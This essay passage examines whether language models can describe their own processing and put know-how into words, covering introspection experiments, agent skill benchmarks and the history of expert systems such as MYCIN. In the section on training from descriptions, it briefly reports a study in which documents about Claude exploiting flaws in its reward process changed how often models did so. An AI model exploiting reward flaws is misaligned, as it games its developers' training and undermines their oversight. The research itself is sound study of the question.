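These results bear on Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's claim that networks cannot make a procedure they have mastered available to the rest of the system. A model that learns a function from examples and then defines it in words has done something like this. But the definition covers only what the model computes, not how. A model can correctly state that its function multiplies by 3 and adds 2 without describing the circuit that does the multiplying. Similarly, Claude is right that it adds, but this does not describe how it adds.

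It is also unclear whether the models examine their own behaviour when they describe their habits. Training on risky choices might strengthen a general association with boldness, which makes both risky choices and the word "bold" more likely. The model would then describe itself accurately because of the training, but without having examined its behaviour. This difference doesn't matter for many practical purposes, but it does matter for predicting what else the model can report, because a shared association of this kind would not help it report the steps of a calculation.

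Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own responses better than another model can. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts and, as a control, trained a second model to predict the first one's responses from the same data. The first model was more accurate on simple tasks, which is evidence of privileged access, but not on more complex ones.

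### Judgements of grammar

Grammar, Chomsky's example of tacit knowledge, allows an unusually direct test. A model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can check, without questioning it, whether "the old house" gets a higher probability than "old the house". They can then ask the model which is grammatical and compare its answer with the probabilities.

In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 models' knowledge of grammar in two ways, by asking for their judgements and by measuring the probabilities they assigned to sentences. Both methods showed that the models knew a good deal of grammar. But although the models' answers were often correct, the researchers found no evidence that a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

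When a model calls a sentence grammatical and also gives it a high probability, both may simply reflect the facts of English. Without a control, this agreement would have been misleading evidence that the model had consulted its own knowledge of the language. Sentences to which two models give different probabilities are more revealing, and on these, a model's stated judgements did not match its own probabilities any better than they matched the other model's.

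### Training models to explain themselves

The failures so far may show only that nobody had taught the models to describe themselves. Several groups have tried to do so.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses other methods of studying networks to find the right answers, and then trains models to give those answers in words. There are three kinds of question:

- What does a feature respond to? A separate program runs the network on many texts and looks for the description, such as "city names", that best predicts when the feature is active.
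- What happens if someone changes the activations? The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", copy in activations from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy.
- What happens without part of the prompt? They run the model on a question with and without a line such as "Hint: B" and compare the answers.

The researchers trained a copy of the model on these questions and gave a different model the same training. Then they tested both on new cases.

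| What the explainer had to describe | Trained copy of the same model | Different model with the same training | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature of Llama 3.1 8B responds to (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of changing activations in Qwen3-8B (exactly right) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of a hint on Qwen3-8B (exactly right) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

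Training clearly helps models describe their own processing. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers depended on the hint. The trained copy also beat the other model every time, and the researchers take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own processing.

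This is a rather weak form of access, because similar models have it too. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did (77.0), and so did a version with further training for conversation (77.1). A Llama model almost nine times as large did worse. Having activations similar to those of the model being described seems to help, whether or not it is the same model.

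For the first two kinds of question, the researchers also insert the activation in question into the explainer's prompt as if it were a word. A different model has to learn to read activations in an unfamiliar format. The large Llama model's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when it started with a better translation of the activations, so part of its disadvantage came from difficulty reading them. The questions about hints avoid this problem because both explainers see the same text. The trained copy had its biggest lead on these questions. This is the strongest of the three results, but it cannot show that only the model itself has the advantage, because the comparison did not include a close relative of Qwen3-8B.

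A model trained in this way also does not necessarily detect anything about itself while it is running, since someone else chooses the activation and asks about it. Its explanations can be only as good as the methods that supplied the answers used in training, and those methods sometimes describe features wrongly or vaguely.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on behaviour that occurs in real conversations. In one case, a Gemma model said that the line of code `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 9, when it gives a number from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI agent guessed that the input names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. With the names "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

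The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict, with "yes" or "no", whether a given change to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models got considerably better at this, including on prompts from another source and on planted hints that they had not trained on. This is encouraging because earlier training of this type hardly carried over. One earlier method improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary test questions. However, Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. A model may be able to confirm that the names mattered when someone suggests it, but not give that explanation when asked for the reason.

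*Position* (2026) argues that training should have the general aim of making what models say about themselves match what they do. For a chain of thought, this would involve changing the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. A developer can bring the two into agreement by correcting the description or changing the behaviour. For example, a model that falsely claims to carry digits might be trained to drop the claim or to start carrying them.

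### Noticing an injected concept

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report an internal state as it occurs. He recorded a model's activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

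Nothing in the conversation pointed to the concept, so an outside observer who had only the text could not have named it. The model also reported the injection before the concept had affected anything it had written, so it was not inferring this from its own words. In this respect, the test is harder to pass by guessing than any of the experiments on hints or habits.

Still, the model failed four times out of five, and the injected patterns are stronger and stranger than what arises in normal use. Part of the success is easy to explain, because adding the pattern for capital letters makes words such as "loud" more likely whatever the question is. More surprisingly, the model reported that something unusual was going on, and did so almost only when this was true. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can name a concept that is active in it. To describe how it adds, it would have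 to report several features and how they influence each other.

### What to believe when a model describes itself

Models describe their own processing most reliably when they had to write it out, as in a long calculation that needs written steps. They also describe their general tendencies fairly well, at least those that training has recently instilled, and they can learn to predict what would change their answers. Their explanations of why they gave a particular answer are much less reliable when a single forward pass was enough to produce it. No experiment has yet shown a model correctly describing, without special training, how it computed something in one pass.

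Claude's report about carrying the 1 belongs to this last and weakest group. It would have been more surprising if Claude had mentioned the estimate. We don't yet know whether a model could learn to mention it, but researchers could now test this. They could train a model on correct descriptions of many traced computations, leaving out arithmetic, and then ask it how it adds. If it described an estimate and a separate last digit, and an unrelated model with the same training did not, the first model would have described a method that nobody had taught it to describe.

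## Written procedures and rules that models can state but not follow

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds well but describes inaccurately how it adds. Models also fail in the opposite way, by stating a rule correctly and then not following it. Telling someone a fact often doesn't give them the related know-how, and some philosophers use this to argue against intellectualism, the view that know-how is knowledge of a fact.

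### Telling someone how to ride a bicycle

If Bill tells Hannah that his bicycle has a flat tyre, she then knows that it does. If he tells her how to ride a bicycle, she still doesn't know how to ride one. Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, bases an argument on this difference:

1. People can easily pass on knowledge of facts, including knowledge of where or when something happens, by telling others.
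2. People cannot easily pass on know-how by telling others.
3. So know-how is not knowledge of a fact.

J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard give an example similar to that of the swimming pupil in the sufficiency objection. A guitarist called David describes to Roger every finger movement in his signature riff. Roger may learn that this is the way to play the riff, but he doesn't learn how to play it. The argument from testimony compares this with knowing where something is, which intellectualists hold is like knowing how to do something. Roger can find out where David is performing just by asking him.

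Cath replies in *Intellectualism and Testimony* that Bill doesn't have the knowledge Hannah wants. To know how to ride a bicycle, she would have to know, of some way of riding, that she could ride that way in her normal physical state. She couldn't, because she has never practised, and Bill can't know something false. Bill knows that he himself could ride that way, and he can pass this on to Hannah, but it doesn't help her.

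The reply also explains why people can sometimes learn how to do something by being told. Suppose Bill tells Hannah that she can open a door by entering 4359 and pulling the handle up. She can already press keys and pull handles, so what he says about her is true, and once she hears it she knows how to open the door. Poston suggests that in a similar case, about tying a knot, the hearer learns only how one ought to tie it. Cath finds this implausible for the door, and it seems odd to deny that Hannah knows how to open it. In *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, Peet also argues that people sometimes gain know-how simply by accepting what a speaker tells them. So the second premise is true of riding a bicycle but not of know-how in general.

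An anti-intellectualist can still object that practice, not information, makes the fact about Hannah true. The swimmer who lost her memory is also a problem for this reply. Unless the memory loss counts as a change in her physical state, she has the kind of fact that Cath says Hannah lacks, but she would still drown.

By Cath's reasoning, written instructions in a prompt should help a model that can already perform each step but doesn't know which steps to take. They should help much less if the model can't perform one of the steps.

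### Correct definitions, wrong examples

When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when asked about the result. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this potemkin understanding, after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

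They define it by comparison with people. An interpretation $f$ of a concept sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid uses, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define haikus wrongly and write them wrongly. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose a person's misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set $S$ of such questions a keystone if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might have,

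$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in the keystone right but its interpretation still differs from $f^*$.

In the main experiment, the keystone was a definition. Seven models were tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and they defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, models still failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example, and just as often when they had to edit one. They were wrong about 27.5% of the time when judging whether something was an example. The reported rate for that task is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.

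Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They point to selected failures and argue that nobody who understood the concept would make such mistakes. The argument is convincing for simple rhymes, but less so for the harder tasks. Plenty of students can define a dominant strategy but struggle to construct a game that has one, and the researchers needed behavioural scientists to identify biases in Reddit posts. Without a human error rate, we can't tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to models.

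In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length, did so in only about 1.5%. But such training didn't reliably close the gap between defining a concept and applying it. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was about as bad as the others at producing examples and worse than most at editing them.

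GPT-4o looks like the swimming pupil, who has the right fact but lacks the skill. An intellectualist can reply that GPT-4o lacked the relevant fact, because a definition of ABAB states what such a poem is, not how to write one. The intellectualist can also deny that GPT-4o knew the definition. Ryle himself thought that someone who could recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but not use it didn't know the distance. But GPT-4o did use the definition, or something like it, to recognize that its own words didn't rhyme. It seems to have had the information available for judging poems but not for writing them, so it is hard to say simply that it knew or didn't know the definition.

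### The right strategy without the right answer

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described two firms that choose where to locate and then what to charge, knowing that customers dislike travelling. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini eight problems based on Hotelling's model, some about two rival cafés. On three of the problems, GPT-5.2 judged separately whether each response identified the right principle and whether it applied it correctly. In one of the three, the models had to infer a rival's costs from its prices.

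Singh asked the question plainly and also tried prompts that structured the model's reasoning. One told the model to state the principles, then make predictions, then decide. The counts below are calculated from Singh's percentages, with 27 responses in each row.

| Model and prompt | Identified the right principle | Applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain question | 8 (29.6%) | 0 |
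| GPT-4.1-mini, principles first | 9 (33.3%) | 1 (3.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 10 (37.0%) | 5 (18.5%) |
| GPT-5-mini, principles first | 7 (25.9%) | 7 (25.9%) |

Across all five prompts, GPT-4.1-mini applied the principle correctly once in 135 responses. Singh concludes that stating the principles first closed the gap for GPT-5-mini. The rates of identifying and applying the right principle did become equal, but partly because the model identified it less often. The same results include a remaining gap of 14.8%, or 4 responses in 27, presumably because four responses identified the principle without applying it and four others applied it without identifying it. Each set of 27 responses comes from only three problems, each asked nine times in slightly different forms, so two or three responses make a big difference to the rates.

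Singh cites Ryle and treats the failures as a lack of knowing how. But applying a principle here meant working out hidden quantities from data, which takes several steps. An intellectualist can say that GPT-4.1-mini knew which principle was relevant but not the further facts about how to get from it to the answer. Ryle's example of a chess player who remembers every maxim but can't see how to apply it suggests that these further facts might not have helped either. Singh didn't test whether they would. One could give the model a worked method for each step and check whether it then got the answer.

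### Procedures written by experts

Giving models written methods is now common. An agent skill, despite its name, is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The software that runs the agent shows it short descriptions of the available skills, and the agent opens those that seem relevant. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections and elsewhere.

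They tested expert-written skills on 87 tasks, such as analysing financial filings and detecting network intrusions. They used 18 combinations of a model and the software running it, with three attempts at each task, and automatic tests determined whether each attempt succeeded. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them.

In one task, the agent had to find monitoring stations at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without a skill, agents improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the statistical distribution that US government hydrologists use for this purpose and the functions for computing it, and success rose to 68.5%. This is much like Bill telling Hannah the door code, because the agents could already call statistical functions and only needed to know which ones.

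Some of the improvement may come from how Li and colleagues chose their tasks and skills. They rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills of unusually high quality, so an average user should expect a smaller improvement. Some of it may also come from programs included in the skills, which the agent can simply run. An agent that runs an expert's program has not necessarily learned how to do what the program does.

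Success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had the skill files, sometimes because the instructions in them led an agent to abandon a simpler method that worked better. The files also helped some agents far more than others. GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1.

One reason may be that models differ in how well they follow instructions. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, derived about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills and had a language model score how closely agents followed the instructions. In one task, the agent had to repair a script using a new set of commands, without the old login command. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100 across all tasks, while several weaker models scored between 57 and 60. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills,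 so they have an interest in showing that skills matter, but no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

Both camps can account for these results. Intellectualists can say that agents often become able to do something after being given true sentences about how to do it, which is evidence against the claim that know-how can't be passed on in words. Ryle's followers can reply that the same sentences help one agent much more than another, so using them well must require something the sentences don't supply. It is also unclear what the agent has gained, since it may do well only while it can read the file, like the amnesic patients who needed someone to explain the tools to them every day. But an agent can find and open the file itself, which makes it more like a cook who uses a recipe book.

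### Procedures that agents write for themselves

If a model could put its know-how for a task into words, those words should help another copy of the model. At first sight, SkillsBench suggests that they don't. Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills, then gave these to fresh agents running the same model, in place of skills written by experts. All three combinations they tested did worse than with no skills. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.1 percentage points, GPT-5.5 by 11.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.5.

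The researchers then examined a few attempts, which they chose mostly because the differences were extreme. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 of the 12 attempts they examined showed no sign that the agent had found the skill, so its content can't have affected the result. With Claude, writing the skill sometimes took the place of doing the task. In one case, the writing agent had already produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

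Skills could mislead the agents that did read them. One skill stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agents that used it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert's skill had warned against this assumption. However, ten days after these attempts, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept millimetres too, which makes even this example less clear. In the most successful case, the writing agent had listed the particular faults in the program that the next agent had to repair, which is closer to passing on the answers than to describing a skill.

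The experiment therefore can't show whether models can put their own skills into words. The writing agents had to produce instructions without first doing the task, so they were predicting what would work rather than describing what they had done. The agents meant to use the instructions often didn't read them. Even useful instructions might not describe how the model that wrote them does the task. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote instructions for column addition, they might well help another copy add long numbers, but they wouldn't describe how Claude adds short ones.

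Similar problems affect instructions that models write from other people's material. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write skills from program code and long documents, using five different methods, and gave the skills to one fixed model. Without skills, this model solved 13.8% of the code tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks in up to three tries. The generated skills made little difference, with averages for the five methods ranging from 10.8% to 14.4% on the code tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on the document tasks. The researchers had kept only tasks that an agent could solve with a reference skill, and they had repeatedly improved the reference skills using test results that the six models could not see.

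Practice seems to make a difference. Che, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MMG2Skill*, gave agents guides that people had written for other people, such as pages from a Minecraft wiki. In another condition, the agent first turned the guide into a skill, attempted the task, worked out what had gone wrong and revised the skill, for up to five attempts. It never saw its official score. These are the average scores out of 100 for six models:

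| Kind of task | No guide | Guide as written | Skill before any attempt | Skill revised after attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using desktop software | 42.7 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 55.7 |
| Minecraft | 43.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 66.1 |
| Card and tile games | 46.7 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

The guides didn't help on their own, partly because they assume that everything goes to plan and that the reader can tell which steps are already done. Turning them into skills helped with desktop software, where written instructions closely match what the agent has to do. In the other two areas, nearly all the improvement came after the agents had tried the task.

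Some of that improvement could come from having more attempts. To check, Che and colleagues gave two of the models the same number of attempts but had them keep the original guide and read notes on their earlier failures. The models did worse this way on desktop software and Minecraft than when they revised a skill, so rewriting the instructions probably helped in itself. But each agent was revising instructions for a task it was about to try again, so its revisions may not help much with other tasks. The revisions also mostly cover what to do next time and don't necessarily describe how the agent produced its earlier actions.

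A better test would have a model practise many tasks of one kind and then write down how it does them. A fresh copy would read this account before attempting new tasks. As a control, another fresh copy would read instructions of the same length written by a copy that had not practised. If the practised model's account helped more, the model would have put into words something it gained from practice. This might be a fact about the tasks, such as which menu contains a certain command, rather than about how the model works.

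### Training on descriptions

A model can also learn from descriptions during training, so it doesn't need to read them when it acts. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one described as answering in German. The training data contained no examples of its answers. A model prompted to reply as this chatbot could then answer in German, but only if the training data had included many paraphrases of the description.

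In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to behaviour that developers worry about. They trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in the way its developers reward it, but contained no examples of it doing so. The models became more or less likely to exploit such flaws depending on what the documents claimed.

These experiments reverse the ones in which models learned a function from examples and could then define it. They seem to favour intellectualism, since the models were trained on declarative sentences and then acted on them without a written rule in the prompt. But the models could already write German, so the description only had to determine when they would do it. Training on a description may help less with a skill that a model lacks.

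Such training also may not always give a model full knowledge of a fact. In another 2023 paper, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A. If a person could say who composed a certain piece but couldn't name anything that composer had written, we would wonder how well they had understood what they were told.

A more demanding experiment would train a model on descriptions of an unfamiliar way of adding, with no worked examples, and then ask it to add numbers without writing out the steps. Researchers could trace the network's computation to see whether it used the new method. If it did, an intellectualist could say that the model had learned a fact about how to add and was acting on it. A follower of Ryle could reply that training had turned the description into a disposition to add in that way, and that the know-how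 was this disposition rather than the fact.

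## Expert systems and the difficulty of getting experts to say what they know

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers tried to give machines skills by writing rules for them to follow. Their programs, called expert systems, applied rules that the builders had obtained from human specialists. The specialists did their work well but often couldn't supply the rules when asked.

### A rule in MYCIN

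Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system, to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. As van Melle reports in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, it grew to about 500 rules. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expert who supplied the rule chose it to indicate how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

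MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as classifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could help and checked their conditions. If a condition was still unresolved, it tried further rules that might settle it. It prompted the doctor for laboratory results and for anything its rules couldn't supply.

Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through an example. Suppose MYCIN is certain that the organism is gram-negative (1.0), fairly confident that it is a rod (0.8) and less confident that it grows in air (0.6). All three values are above 0.2, the minimum for a condition to count as true, so the rule fires. MYCIN takes the lowest value and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty factor:

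$$\min(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) \times 0.8 = 0.48.$$

If another rule then supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN would combine the two as 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48), which is 0.74.

When MYCIN displayed a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used. These explanations were faithful because MYCIN recorded each rule as it applied it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no such record of its addition when it generated an explanation that described carrying the 1. But MYCIN's record covered only the program's reasoning, so it couldn't show whether the doctor who had supplied a rule reasoned in the same way.

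### Why acquiring knowledge was the bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, who helped lead the Stanford work on expert systems, argues in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's performance depends mainly on its specialist knowledge and much less on its method of inference. Programmers could reuse a method of inference, but they had to get the knowledge for each new subject from people, so Feigenbaum called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck. He thought experts were unable, rather than unwilling, to share much of what they knew, and wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing".

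His main example is PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from a breathing test. Its builders took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections and kept the rest, so most of their work was finding out what a lung specialist knew. They went through 100 cases with a physiologist and arrived at 55 rules that were not in any textbook. This took under 50 hours of the physiologist's time and under 20 person-weeks of the builders' time. The rules sometimes led to wrong diagnoses, and the gaps and inconsistencies surprised and frustrated the physiologist. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert's diagnosis about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two had to match.

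This was a success, though on a narrow task. It doesn't show that the physiologist had been using those 55 rules all along, because different methods can lead to the same diagnoses. Some rules may have taken shape only during the interviews. According to van Melle, experts who were new to MYCIN often struggled with how it chained rules together, but soon learned to structure their knowledge to suit it. Some felt that writing rules had made their view of the subject more consistent.

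Other knowledge didn't fit the format. One doctor said that he would ask about a certain skin lesion only if he already suspected the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN's rules were supposed to work independently, but this one could be used only after other rules had pointed to *Pseudomonas*. Shortliffe and his colleagues had to add a special procedure for such cases. The doctor's skill included knowing when to ask a question as well as what the answer would mean.

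### How knowledge engineers questioned experts

When Feigenbaum described an earlier program to the British AI researcher Donald Michie in 1968, Michie called the work "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum shortened this to "knowledge engineering".

Hoffman, in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, divides the engineers' methods into analysing the tasks that experts usually perform, interviewing them, and giving them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without asking about it. An engineer who wanted to capture a lung specialist's skill might combine these methods as follows:

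1. Interview the specialist about the diagnoses she makes, the evidence she uses and some typical cases.
2. Give her the records of past patients and have her think aloud as she diagnoses them. Then go through the transcript and mark each conclusion and the evidence that led to it.
3. Write the names of diseases on cards and ask her to sort them into piles and explain what the diseases in each pile have in common. Then ask her to sort them again in a different way.
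4. Pick three diseases and ask how two of them are alike but differ from the third. If she says that two are reversible, have her rate every disease for reversibility. Repeating this with other sets of three produces a grid of diseases and the features that distinguish them.
5. Turn the results into rules, run them on new cases and ask her to correct the mistakes.

An interview can fail because of either the engineer or the expert. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* points out that an engineer who doesn't know the subject may not know what to ask, and that experts may not remember how they perform a task that has become automatic.

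In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (1990), Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues compared structured interviews, thinking aloud, card sorting and a method in which experts arrange concepts in a hierarchy, testing eight experts in each of two fields. Thinking aloud was the least efficient method, although engineers commonly used it. In another study, they asked people who knew nothing about a field the same kind of questions, and these people produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. Engineers therefore can't assume that a plausible set of rules contains any expertise.

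Later researchers developed cognitive task analysis, which uses structured interviews to find out what experts notice and decide while they work. Militello (2026) describes a version from 1998 for practitioners who had not studied psychology.

### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons teach by describing what they do, so researchers can measure how much they leave out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as possible. An investigator then studied the recordings and asked each surgeon in an interview what they had been deciding and which parts were difficult. The researchers used the interviews to compile a checklist of 26 essential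 steps and a list of decisions, then counted how many of these each surgeon had described while teaching.

| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% of decisions |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The checklist came from the same three surgeons, so these figures compare what they said while teaching with what they said under closer questioning. A surgeon who omitted an item may still have been able to state it. For example, the checklist includes getting the patient's consent and making sure that the equipment works, which a surgeon could easily state but might not think worth mentioning. Knowing how hard one can push the camera without causing harm is more likely to be difficult to put into words.

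*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a stronger test, because three surgeons other than those being tested helped produce the list of steps. The test concerned cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon cuts an airway through the front of the neck. While teaching, three experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In later interviews, they described 20 of the 46 items on the list without prompting and another 11 with it. Some of the remaining 15 may be things that the other surgeons do and these three don't.

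Sullivan and colleagues also cite two randomised studies in which surgical trainees learned better from courses based on cognitive task analysis. This is better evidence that the interviews recover real knowledge, since plausible but invented accounts would be unlikely to help trainees. But the method takes trained analysts about 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise they capture.

### Four explanations of the difficulty

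Feigenbaum thought that experts have the knowledge but can't easily reach it, and that a second person can uncover it by carefully analyzing many cases. The surgeons' improvement when prompted supports this view. Sullivan and colleagues add that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts lose conscious access to its steps. If so, the surgeons can't simply be remembering the steps when interviewed. They may instead be working out what they must have decided, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested people do when they explain their own responses.

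Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". When people recognise a face, they rely on its features without attending to them separately, and a pianist who concentrates on her fingers may lose track of the music. Polanyi thought a skill can't consist entirely of unspoken sentences that an interviewer could draw out. Experts can offer useful maxims, but applying a maxim takes further tacit knowledge, which is close to Ryle's point about the chess player. If he is right, some of the skill will remain unstated however good the questions are. The surgeons' 15 missing items are consistent with that, but better questions might have recovered them.

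Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that there may be no rules to find. In their view, beginners follow rules, but experts see what to do because a situation resembles ones they have met before. An interviewer who insists on rules therefore makes the expert recall the ones she used as a beginner. In one of their demonstrations, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that strong play doesn't always need conscious calculation, but Kaplan may still have been following rules unconsciously. PUFF's agreement with its expert also suggests that rules can match expert judgement, at least on narrow tasks.

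The sociologist Harry Collins attributed the difficulty to how skills spread. In 1974 he published a study of British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. None had succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. The builders didn't always know which details mattered, so they couldn't have put them all in an article, but a visitor could copy them. One such detail was the length of an electrical lead. Once somebody discovers that the length matters, they can write it down, so this part of the builders' knowledge was tacit only for a time.

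In *Collective Practical Knowledge is a Fragmented Interrogative Capacity*, Habgood-Coote cites Collins's lasers as a case in which laboratories lacked know-how because they lacked people with hands-on experience. He also argues that a group can know how to do something that none of its members knows how to do. Researchers described to 116 people a team of specialists who together build a space shuttle. The participants strongly agreed that the organisation knows how to build one (6.48 on a scale from 1 to 7) and mostly rejected the claim that each member knows how (1.68). In such a case, a knowledge engineer who interviewed a single expert would miss most of the know-how, even if the expert could describe everything she did.

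### Learning rules from examples

Experts who can't state a rule can usually say what they would decide in a particular case. Michie therefore proposed that programs should learn rules from examples of such decisions. In the late 1970s, he set a problem about chess endgames that led the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan to develop ID3, a program that learns decision trees. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, in which each answer determines the next question.

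ID3 chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty about the class. If a fraction $p_i$ of the examples in a set $S$ belongs to class $i$, the uncertainty is

$$H(S) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A question $A$ divides $S$ into smaller sets $S_v$, one for each answer $v$, and the reduction in uncertainty is

$$G(S,A) = H(S) - \sum_v \frac{|S_v|}{|S|}\,H(S_v).$$

Suppose four of eight patients have an infection, so the uncertainty is 1. Three of the four patients with a fever are infected, and so is one of the four without. Knowing whether a patient has a fever reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.19. If a blood test perfectly separates the infected patients from the others, it reduces the uncertainty by 1, and ID3 will put the test at the top of its decision tree.

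Rules learned from examples could be more accurate than the rules experts gave. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one from a plant expert and one that a program had learned from about 300 diseased plants. On new plants, the learned rules were right over 97% of the time and the expert's rules about 72%. The expert's stated rules left out information that was in the examples, but the comparison doesn't show how well the expert himself diagnosed plants.

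The new difficulty was that people often couldn't understand what a program had learned. Quinlan's decision trees classified chess positions correctly, but chess experts couldn't make sense of them. In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. The weak criterion requires only that a program improve its performance by learning from data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion requires that people perform the task better after studying the result.

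Michie's ultra-strong criterion is useful because it tests whether an explanation improves people's performance, not whether it seems clear. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues applied it in 2018 and found that people did better at some tasks after reading rules that a program had learned. But a related 2021 study of a simple game found that learned rules could also make people play worse. An explanation can also meet the criterion without being faithful. Claude's account of column addition could help people add even though it doesn't describe how Claude adds.

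### Extracting rules from trained networks

By the 1990s, researchers were also trying to turn trained neural networks into rules. In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method for deriving rules from a network's weights. For example, a unit might have three inputs, each either on or off, and become active when its total input exceeds 7. If each input that is on contributes 4, the unit follows the rule "active if at least two of the three inputs are on". Such rules are compact, but finding them by checking every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, since 20 inputs have over a million combinations. Towell and Shavlik made the search easier by grouping similar weights.

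Mark Craven and Shavlik's 1996 program Trepan built a decision tree from a network's answers, without needing to examine its weights. It used the network like an expert who never gets tired, and had it classify cases, including invented ones. Researchers judged such trees partly by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. High fidelity makes a tree useful for predicting the network's answers, but it isn't evidence that the network reaches them by working through the tree's questions.

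### Language models that write down human practice

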